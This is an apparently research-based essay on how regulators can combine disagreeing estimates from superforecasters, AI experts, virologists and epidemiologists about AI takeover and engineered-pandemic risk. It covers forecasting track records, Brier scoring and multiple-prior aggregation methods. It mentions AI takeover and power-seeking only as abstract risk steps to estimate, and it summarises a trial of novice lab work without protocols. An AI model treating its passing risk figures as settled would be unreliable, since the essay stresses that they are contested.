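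Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad argues that strong claims about the distant future should start with very low probabilities and keep them until someone provides substantial evidence. He was replying to the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had pointed out that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. They were discussing the value of protecting the distant future, but a regulator faces a similar problem with Ord's estimate. If she gives it a 1% chance of being right and otherwise accepts the superforecasters' 0.01%, her own estimate is about 0.043%, more than four times theirs. Thorstad would object that even the 1% needs an argument, since people can invent countless alarming claims and most of them must have tiny probabilities.

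### What each group stands to gain

People who work for AI companies have an obvious reason to give low estimates, because fear of AI could lead governments to restrict their products. They may also have reasons to give high ones, because a warning that a system could end civilisation suggests that it is powerful, and large companies can afford to comply with safety rules that might ruin small competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that if an easy way to kill millions of people became available, someone would eventually use it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that such warnings rest on limited evidence, but his position at an AI company doesn't show whether his warning overstates or understates the risk.

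Field's results for industry are also mixed. His 14 industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, which fits their interests. But they disagreed more strongly that safety work slows progress and wastes time (an average of 1.86, compared with 2.29 for academics). With so few industry respondents, either difference could be due to chance.

Virologists who modify dangerous viruses may lose funding if others think their work is too risky. Ron Fouchier made his estimate of one escape in 33 billion years while the US government was withholding new money from research like his. He knew his laboratory better than his critics did, but he also had more to lose. The critics had interests too, since governments that fear pandemics have more use for epidemiologists and centres for health security.

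Specialists whose funders want them to study a threat have a reason to find it serious. The foundation Coefficient Giving has made over $290 million in biosecurity grants and is especially concerned about engineered pandemics. Thorstad also mentions a $1.5 million prize for short arguments about AI risk. He thinks this money buys prestige for ideas that would otherwise seem less serious, draws researchers to some topics and away from others, and favours opinions that the funders share. This can happen even if researchers are honest, because funders can choose people who already agree with them. Thorstad has a professional stake in his conclusions too, since he has written a book manuscript against the movement's focus on the distant future.

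A regulator can allow for interest with the same formula she used for selection. Suppose a virologist whose project is under review would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 70% of the time if it were dangerous. If the regulator starts with a 20% probability that the project is dangerous, hearing him call it safe should lower that probability only to 16%, while hearing him call it dangerous should raise it to 43%. She learns most from people who speak against their own interest, such as a virologist who wants his own experiments stopped or a biosecurity specialist who thinks his own field has too much money.

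### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about people whom researchers follow over time.

| What researchers could observe | If knowledge explains the gap | If selection explains it | If interest explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' estimates before they entered the field | Much like other people's | Already different | Much like other people's |
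| Estimates by randomly chosen outsiders after months of study | Move towards the specialists' | Stay about the same | Stay about the same |
| Specialists' estimates after they leave for unrelated work | Stay about the same | Stay about the same | Move back towards other people's |

The tournament came closest to testing the second prediction. If the AI experts had known something they could put into an argument, four months of discussion should have moved the superforecasters towards them, but few people changed their minds. Some participants said later that people had lost energy by the time the teams mixed, and that comment threads were a poor place to discuss such complicated questions. In the adversarial collaboration, selected sceptics spent many more hours with the arguments and still gave very low estimates. These results count against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation,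 but experts may still have judgment that takes years to acquire.

The tournament couldn't test whether knowledge explains the groups' different estimates for pathogens, because the organisers kept catastrophe and extinction out of the discussions. The superforecasters never saw the experts' reasons for their estimates, so they could hardly have learned from them.

A better study would draw virologists, epidemiologists and machine learning researchers at random from lists of published authors, and pay them enough that most would answer. It would ask what they thought before they entered their field, who funds them, and what they have read about the risk. It would also include people who have left alignment or biosecurity, and let some respondents answer anonymously to see whether employees and grant recipients then give different estimates. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered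 pandemics* calls for a large survey of this kind. One reader replied that virologists know too little about AI to judge the whole risk, and suggested asking them about particular steps, such as whether a beginner could carry out a key laboratory technique.

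## Which groups have forecast accurately

Until someone runs a study like that, a regulator can check how accurately each group forecast the answers to questions that have since been answered. No group has a track record of forecasting takeovers or engineered pandemics. But researchers have scored forecasts about some of the steps involved, including how fast AI improves, what beginners can do in a laboratory and how an epidemic grows once it has started.

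### How to score a probability

The most common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, define it as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability someone gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

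Suppose three people forecast whether a disease will reach each of four towns next month, and it reaches only the first. Each person's score is the average of their squared errors, so lower is better. The first person said 70%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and scores (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4, or about 0.04. The second said 50% for every town and scores 0.25. The third was certain that the disease would reach the first two towns and miss the others. She also scores 0.25, because her one wrong forecast adds 1 to the total, as much as four forecasts of 50%.

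Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event really has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 10% can expect a score of 0.09, one who says 30% can expect 0.13, and one who says 0% can expect 0.10. Ruling out the event entirely worsens the expected score by only 0.01, so a short record won't reveal that a forecaster treats unlikely things as impossible.

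### Beginners in a laboratory

The clearest comparison between disciplines concerns the capability needed to cause an engineered pandemic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models without safety filters. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions, with no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many finished all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

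The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were available. The table shows each group's median forecast of the share who would finish.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

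The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the least accurate. Their median forecast was 23 percentage points too high for the internet group and 35 too high for the AI group, while the superforecasters' was 1 and 11 points too high. Hong and colleagues counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, but excluding them wouldn't make the virologists' forecast accurate, because at most five of the 64 people in each group who attended nearly every session succeeded.

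The virologists seem to have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. Hong and colleagues pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate is closer to the virologists' ratio. The virologists' main error was forecasting a 30% success rate for people who had only the internet. Virologists get plenty of feedback on their own experiments, but the beginners they know have usually had someone beside them, so they may have underrated how much that person helps.

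The samples were small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The gaps between the virologists and the other two groups came closest. Chance alone would produce a gap as large about 6.5% of the time for the AI group and 18% of the time for the internet group. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the order of the three groups robust, but that is too strong a word, because the order stayed the same in just over 75% of the samples it redrew at random.

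The institute also scored all 77 respondents on 12 questions whose outcomes it knew, and none of the 17 virologists were among the best 15, who were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If a person's group made no difference, 15 people drawn at random from the 77 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. The institute admits that its cut-off was arbitrary, and the test still rests on a single trial, so a group that misjudged the beginners in it would have been wrong on many of the questions at once.

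The results changed forecasters' estimates of the danger very little. The institute had also asked for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute wrote in its summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but by its own count 26 lowered them, 30 made no change and nine raised them.

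The institute asked respondents to imagine a later trial in which 50% of participants succeeded, instead of 5%. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. Because a tenfold increase in success raised the estimated risk only about fourfold, respondents apparently regarded beginners' skill as only one of several things an attacker needs. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial still disagreed about outbreaks. Their median was 0.18%, but the middle half ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%.

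### The speed of AI progress

The specialists forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' forecasts with those answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

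| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58. Answering 50% to all four would have scored 0.25, so the experts were also badly wrong. If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would make them about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts would. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

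The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on the tournament's climate technology questions. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it wasn't. The virologists' forecasts fit this pattern too, since they expected more from beginners than any other group did.

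Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

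Events since then have widened the specialists' lead on AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person three hours, but it did so in April.

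Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030. But he lists his own wrong forecasts, and most of them were too cautious. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

AI researchers have not always forecast AI progress well. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Biosecurity experts and generalist forecasters also expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a troubleshooting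 test.

The heads of AI companies had the most to gain from high expectations, yet their forecasts were among the most accurate. A regulator who discounted them for self-interest would have been less accurate on this question. Their accuracy here doesn't make them reliable on safety, where the same self-interest might lower their estimates of risk. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, which fits the economists' view that adoption is slow.

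Superforecasters have been slow to correct the mistake. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

AI forecasters therefore share the superforecasters' weakness on this subject, even though they now do about as well on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. Every step in a chain like Carlsmith's is a conditional question, and Alexander adds that AI systems did markedly worse on such questions when the Forecasting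 Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

### Epidemics

Experts on disease have beaten the general public at forecasting epidemics. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020, asking for four forecasts for the end of that year.

| Question | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Outcome |
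|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 |

The experts did best on the death rate in the UK, perhaps because they knew of early estimates. Both groups were overconfident. Recchia and colleagues asked for a range that had a 75% chance of containing each answer, so well-calibrated ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the laypeople's contained 0.5. Laypeople who were good with numbers did only slightly better than other laypeople. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a similar result for British healthcare workers, who made better forecasts than other people in March 2020 but still greatly underestimated what was coming.

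The 140 experts were mostly statisticians and mathematical modellers, with 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, so the survey can't show which discipline forecasts epidemics best. Even disease modellers had trouble forecasting early in the pandemic. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey from mid-March 2020, part of the project behind McAndrew and Reich's *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. It asked 18 modellers how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. The true number was above the ranges that 15 of them gave.

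Experienced generalists have forecast about as accurately as the specialists. In early May 2020, the modellers' median forecast for American deaths that year was 256,000, and that of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 197,000. The modellers came closer to the official count of 379,705, but Recchia and colleagues cite other COVID-19 questions on which Metaculus users appear to have been more accurate. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) combines forecasts that 404 users of two such sites made in the first half of 2021. The users' combined forecasts of weekly American cases missed by 33.5% on average, compared with 32.8% for a combination of up to 48 computer models. For deaths, the users missed by 7% and the models by 10%.

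*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) compared experts with non-experts in a public forecasting contest in the summer of 2021. Of the 90 participants, 21 said they had professional experience in modelling infectious disease or a related field. Two weeks ahead, the experts' combined forecast of cases was slightly better than the non-experts', but for deaths, which group did better depended on the scoring method. The experts were better calibrated on cases, with 90% ranges that contained the true number 77% of the time, compared with 54% for the non-experts. Combining everyone's forecasts beat either group alone. However, most people submitted only one forecast, and the researchers themselves supplied 22% of the forecasts.

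Local knowledge didn't give experts a clear advantage either. During the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Munday and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of the disease, about half of whom were working in or just back from the affected area at each interview. Each month, the experts estimated the chance that cases in particular districts would pass certain thresholds. Their average forecasts scored about as well as those of two mathematical models, and the models tended to rank districts by risk better.

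Regulators can easily choose the wrong experts, because the most visible ones may be the least calibrated. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Tetlock, who found that political experts who advised governments and spoke to the media more often were also more overconfident. This may be because reporters prefer confident people or because confident people seek out reporters.

### From short-run accuracy to rare, distant events

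People who trust superforecasters on extinction usually reason that forecasters who are accurate on questions with known answers will also be accurate about extinction. The tournament's organisers hoped to test this by checking whether the most accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. However, a tournament of 169 people would have revealed only a strong link, and 38 questions measure each person's skill imprecisely.

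Narayanan and Kapoor object that logarithmic scoring seldom reveals who exaggerates tiny risks, and their objection also applies to the Brier score. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen. The first person's penalty is 0.0001 and the other's is practically zero. A forecaster who says 51% instead of 50% on an everyday question adds 0.0101 to her penalty if the answer is no, which is about a hundred times the gap between the first two penalties.

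Underestimates are just as hard to detect until the event happens. The Ebola experts scored best when forecasting whether a district would have 20 or more cases in a month, which few districts did. But they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 in January 2020, and it had 22.

The success of the formula that assumed no change is a more serious problem for the inference. It did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. It would also give AI takeover no chance in any year, and be right every year until a takeover happened. A forecaster can earn an excellent record by leaning towards the status quo, and a regulator can't learn from that record whether the forecaster would notice something new approaching. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) likewise describes excellent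 forecasters as imperfectly suited to long-term questions.

AI specialists have a better record on the newest developments, but that record covers only the first of Carlsmith's steps. It does weaken one reason for a low risk estimate, the expectation of slow progress. The panel experts put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the tournament's superforecasters assumed slow progress and would have made the same adjustment, their 2.13% estimate would rise to about 11%, close to the AI experts' 12%. But the AI experts also underestimated progress, so their estimate might rise too.

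More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answers will show how accurate the forecasts were eight years ahead, but 2100 is much further off.

### The best record on each kind of question

| Kind of question | Who has done better | Strength of the evidence |
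|---|---|---|
| What untrained people can do in a laboratory | Superforecasters, then biosecurity experts, then virologists | One trial, with differences that could be chance |
| How fast AI improves | AI company leaders and AI experts, ahead of superforecasters and the public | Consistent since 2022, but the questions overlap heavily |
| How a current epidemic will develop | Disease experts and practised generalists, both far ahead of laypeople | Several studies, mostly looking weeks or months ahead |
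| Whether someone will release a pathogen, AI will seek power, or civilisation will recover | Nobody | No scored forecasts |

A regulator has good reason to prefer AI experts to superforecasters on when AI will reach a given ability, and weaker reason to prefer superforecasters to virologists on what beginners will be able to do with AI's help. This doesn't settle whose estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe to use, because the groups disagree most about the events in the last row.

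## Ways to build a set of probabilities from partial experts

Nobody has a record of forecasting whether someone will release a pathogen or whether AI will seek power, but a regulator who has to act now needs a set of probabilities. She could rely on one discipline, include all of them, ask each one only about the step it studies, weight people by their measured accuracy, or grade her sources by how much she trusts them. These methods can lead her to opposite decisions on the same policy.

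Suppose she asks three groups for the chance that someone will deliberately cause an engineered pandemic within a fixed period, and virologists say 0.02%, security specialists 0.05% and epidemiologists 0.5%. As in the opening example, a policy that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth its price if the probability is above 0.2%. Under maxmin expected utility, she judges the policy by the highest estimate in the set.

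### One discipline or all of them

Admitting only one discipline gives the regulator a clear standard for who counts as an expert, but her decision then depends on which discipline she picks. She rejects the policy if she admits only virologists and adopts it if she admits only epidemiologists. Each group has had to guess about the steps it doesn't study. The virologists' 0.02% includes a guess about terrorists, and the epidemiologists' 0.5% includes a guess about laboratory work. She has no neutral reason to prefer one set of guesses over the other.

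She could instead include every group's median and every value in between, a range of 0.02% to 0.5%. She would then adopt the policy. This method avoids ranking the groups, but the most extreme groups set the range, however small they are.

Crès and colleagues prefer to limit each expert's weight, which would reduce this problem. Suppose there are ten experts and each must get between 5% and 15% of the weight. If nine experts give a probability of 0.4 and one gives 0.1, the range is 0.355 to 0.385, while if nine give 0.1 and one gives 0.4, it is 0.115 to 0.145. The regulator has to choose the limits, which may reflect both what she knows about the experts' reliability and how much she dislikes uncertainty.

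### Experts who give ranges

Careful experts may themselves refuse to give a single number. If expert i holds a set of probabilities C_i, Crès and colleagues define the decision maker's set as

$$C_0 = \left\{ \sum_i \lambda_i p_i \;:\; \lambda \in \Lambda,\; p_i \in C_i \right\}$$

where λ is a list of weights that add up to 1, and Λ contains all the lists the decision maker allows. She takes one probability from each expert's set, averages them using one of the allowed lists, and repeats this for every possible choice.

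Suppose the virologists now say 0.01% to 0.1% and the epidemiologists 0.2% to 2%. If the regulator gives each group half the weight, her range is 0.105% to 1.05%. If she allows any weights at all, the range is 0.01% to 2%, which covers both groups' ranges. If she gives the epidemiologists between 10% and 50% of the weight, it is 0.029% to 1.05%. The top of her range falls below the 0.2% threshold only if she gives the epidemiologists less than about 5% of the weight.

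Crès and colleagues also prove that she doesn't need to see the experts' probabilities. Each expert can score each option using his own worst estimate, and she can average the scores under every weighting she allows and take the lowest average. With 1,000 units at stake, the virologists would score doing nothing at −1 and the policy at −1.1, and the epidemiologists would score them at −20 and −18.2. If the epidemiologists can have up to half the weight, the lowest averages are −10.5 for doing nothing and −9.65 for the policy, the same scores she would get from a probability of 1.05%. This could help with engineered pandemics, where specialists may not want to publish their reasoning, but it works only if everyone agrees on how bad each outcome would be.

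Crès and colleagues warn against keeping only the estimates that all the experts accept. In their example, one expert thinks an event has at least a 50% chance and another thinks it has at most a 50% chance. The only figure both accept is exactly 50%, so the regulator would act as if she were certain of it, although neither expert is.

Their rule does have a strong argument behind it. Brian Hill, a decision theorist at the French business school HEC Paris, considers decision makers whose score for an option depends only on the experts' scores for that option. In *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (2018), he shows that averaging with a set of weights is the only such rule that never overrules the experts when they all prefer one option to another.

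### Agreement for opposite reasons

Hill's later paper, *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that we should always adopt a probability on which the experts agree. In its example, two members of a central bank committee are considering a rise in interest rates. Laura, a labour market specialist, thinks there is a 90% chance that the rise will do little harm to jobs and a 10% chance that it will do little harm to real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, gives the opposite figures. Both conclude that there is a 9% chance that jobs and real estate will both suffer little harm, so any weighted average of their answers is also 9%. If the regulator instead used each specialist's figure for their own subject and treated the two events as independent, the answer would be 81%.

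The same thing could happen with pandemics, where it could exaggerate the danger. Imagine a security specialist who thinks there is a 1% chance of an attempt and, because he assumes the biology is easy, a 50% chance that an attempt would succeed. A virologist assumes that terrorists are common, so she thinks there is a 50% chance of an attempt, but only a 1% chance that it would succeed. Both put the chance of a successful attack at 0.5%, which is above the threshold. If the regulator uses each expert's estimate only for their own subject, the chance is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

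Most methods of averaging can't do this, because they give each person one weight for every subject. Hill proposes giving each person a separate weight for each subject. In the simplest version, the regulator picks the probabilities q that minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,(q_j - p_{ij})^2$$

where p_ij is expert i's probability for subject j and w_ij is the expert's weight on that subject. Her estimate for each subject is then the weighted average of the answers on that subject.

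She still has to decide how much weight to give the outsider. If the specialist on each step gets 90% and the outsider 10%, her estimate for each step is 5.9%, and the chance of a successful attack is 0.35%. Giving the outsiders a tenth of the weight multiplies the estimate by 35 and reverses her decision. Averaging on a ratio scale, which Hill's method also allows, would keep the chance of a successful attack at about 0.02%.

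### Each discipline on its own step

Giving outsiders no weight means asking each discipline only about its own step and multiplying the answers. This multiplies the experts' ranges as well as their probabilities. In the invented example below, each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Who estimates it | Low | Geometric middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts an attack | Security specialists | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
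| The attempt succeeds | Virologists | 2% | 6.3% | 20% |
| The pathogen spreads widely | Epidemiologists | 5% | 15.8% | 50% |
| All three | Nobody | 0.001% | 0.03% | 1% |

Each group's estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the product of the estimates is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The geometric midpoint of the product's range is about 0.03%, roughly 30 times the low figure and a thirtieth of the high one. This is below the 0.2% threshold, so a regulator who used it would reject the policy. Under maxmin expected utility, she would use the high figure of 1% and adopt the policy.

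Using a middle estimate doesn't solve her problem, because several are possible. Multiplying the midpoints of the three ranges (5.5%, 11% and 27.5%) gives 0.17%, just under the threshold. The midpoint between 0.001% and 1% is 0.5%, well over it.

Asking about steps makes the best use of what each discipline knows. But in the example, the regulator produced the 1% figure herself by combining three groups' highest estimates, and nobody else has said that the risk is 1%. That figure is the only one that matters under maxmin expected utility.

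### Combinations that nobody believes

The highest estimates for different steps may describe different attackers. Suppose the security specialists' 10% combines a 9% chance of an attempt by amateurs and a 1% chance of an attempt by a state. Suppose also that the virologists' 20% chance of success applies to a state laboratory, and their 2% to amateurs. The chance of a successful attempt is then 9% × 2% + 1% × 20%, or 0.38%. Even if the pathogen has a 50% chance of spreading widely, the total is 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% she got by multiplying the highest figures. This is just below the threshold, even though the calculation uses the top of the specialists' range and applies the virologists' estimates as they meant them.

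The best way to exclude such combinations is to ask more precise questions. The regulator can first have the security specialists describe the likely attackers, then ask the virologists about each kind of attacker separately, and then ask the epidemiologists about the pathogens each kind could produce.

If she can't go back to the experts, she can trim the range mathematically. Hill builds sets by starting from a central estimate and including every probability within a certain distance of it. In Hill (2025), a seminar on *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, such sets appear as ellipses, which leave out the corners of a rectangle. Applied to the three steps on a ratio scale, the idea is to keep every combination for which

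$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \left(\log_{10} q_j - \log_{10} m_j\right)^2 \le 0.25$$

where m_j is the middle estimate for step j. Any one step can still reach the end of its range, but only if the other two stay in the middle. The product now runs from about 0.004% to 0.23%, so the range covers a factor of about 54 instead of a thousand. The top is barely above the threshold, and a slightly smaller distance would reverse the decision.

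She could also treat every value in a range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale and the three steps as independent. The product then has a 90% chance of being between 0.005% and 0.21%, and a 6% chance of exceeding the threshold. But someone who is willing to say how likely each value is no longer needs a set of priors. She could use the average, about 0.06%, and reject the policy.

Both kinds of trimming assume that the high estimates are unlikely to be right together, which could be wrong. AI that explained laboratory work to anyone who asked might tempt more people to try, help more of them succeed, and help them choose a pathogen that spreads. If so, all three high estimates would be right together, and trimming would remove the combination the regulator most needs to consider. Before she drops a combination, she should ask the experts to describe a world in which it would be true,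 and keep it if they can.

Trimming doesn't help with missing steps either. The chain in the example has no estimate of how governments would respond, and the regulator has no discipline to ask about recovery from an AI disaster.

### Weighting people by measured accuracy

The regulator could use tests to decide who counts as an expert. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues first proposed in 1988 and which Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives three figures, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

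The expert's statistical accuracy, also called the calibration score, depends on where the true values fall. Over many questions, 5% should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest figure. The method measures the mismatch by

$$2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where N is the number of questions, s_k is the share of true values in interval k, and p_k is the share that should be there. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert who answers ten questions and has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in the four intervals scores about 0.83. One with 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002, because six of the ten answers surprised her.

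A person could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. Someone who says that between 5% and 10% of a population has been exposed to a hazard is more informative than someone who says between 3% and 90%. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Within a study, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

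The method can give most experts no weight. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions on topics such as fish catches. Their accuracy scores ranged from less than two billionths to 0.45, and two of the nine received all the weight. The weighted combination of those two scored 0.93, while an equal average of all nine scored 0.04.

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies from 2006 to 2015. Only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In 13 of the studies, the method gave all the weight to one person. The weighted combination was more accurate than an equal average in 26 studies. It also did better in 26 studies when researchers used some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. In 2017, the US National Academies recommended the method for estimating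 the cost of carbon emissions.

These results show that the method finds people who answer calibration questions well, but not that those people are right about the questions of interest. Researchers had learned the answers to the questions of interest in only two of 45 earlier studies and in none of the 33. For engineered pandemics, the regulator could test virologists on unpublished laboratory results and epidemiologists on current outbreaks. It is hard to think of good test questions for a security specialist's estimate of the chance that someone will attempt an attack. Colson and Cooke accept that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour. They think the method suits questions such as how toxic a new substance is to humans, which scientists could measure in theory but not in practice.

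For AI takeover, a regulator could test machine learning researchers on the next year's AI systems and alignment researchers on how those systems will behave in safety tests. She couldn't test anyone on whether humanity would recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster. If she gave no weight to people she couldn't test, she would leave the least understood steps to people who had proved themselves on other steps.

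The classical model can still narrow the range of estimates for steps that have good test questions. In the three-step example, the highest product is 1%, five times the threshold. If testing showed that the virologists who said 4% or less were the accurate ones, it would fall to 0.2%, even with the other two groups' ranges unchanged. The trial of laboratory beginners, whose success virologists greatly overestimated, is the sort of result that could do this.

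The method is also fairly demanding, according to Hanea and Nane in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Most of the studies Colson and Cooke reviewed involved interviews or meetings in person, and experts the World Health Organization questioned remotely did less well. The weights also don't account for how much the experts' evidence overlaps, so two accurate virologists who rely on the same experiments count as separate sources.

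### Wider sets for bigger decisions

The regulator could instead keep several sets and choose between them according to the decision. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, represents a person's beliefs by a series of sets, each inside the next. The smallest set contains the estimates she would use if she relied on every judgment she holds, however tentative. The larger sets rely only on judgments she is more sure of, so they rule out less. Hill's principle is that a decision with more at stake requires more confidence in the beliefs behind it. Under the cautious version of the rule, an act f has the value

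$$\min_{p \in D(f)} E_p[u(f)]$$

where D(f) is the set that fits the stakes. This is maxmin expected utility with a set that can change from one decision to another.

Hill compares the series to a scientific community, with leading scientists in the centre, widening to all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally everyone. A claim that only the leading scientists all accept gets limited confidence, and one that everyone accepts gets a lot. This ranks people by status, which Burgman and colleagues found to be a poor guide to accuracy, so a regulator could instead put the groups with the best test results in the centre.

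The three-step example gives one possible series of sets. The smallest contains only the middle estimate of 0.03%, the next is the trimmed range of 0.004% to 0.23%, and the largest is the full range of 0.001% to 1%. Suppose a town with a thousandth of the country's population is considering the policy for itself. The cost and the possible loss are both a thousandth as large, so the threshold is still 0.2%. If the town's stakes are low enough for it to use the smallest set, it should reject the policy, while the national regulator, who uses the largest set, should adopt it. Hill would defend this difference by arguing that the nation has more to lose by trusting a reassuring estimate that may be wrong.

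Climate scientists already report confidence separately from probability. Hill cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Its best estimate is 3°C. The panel has high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. Pandemic specialists could report their estimates for each step in the same way.

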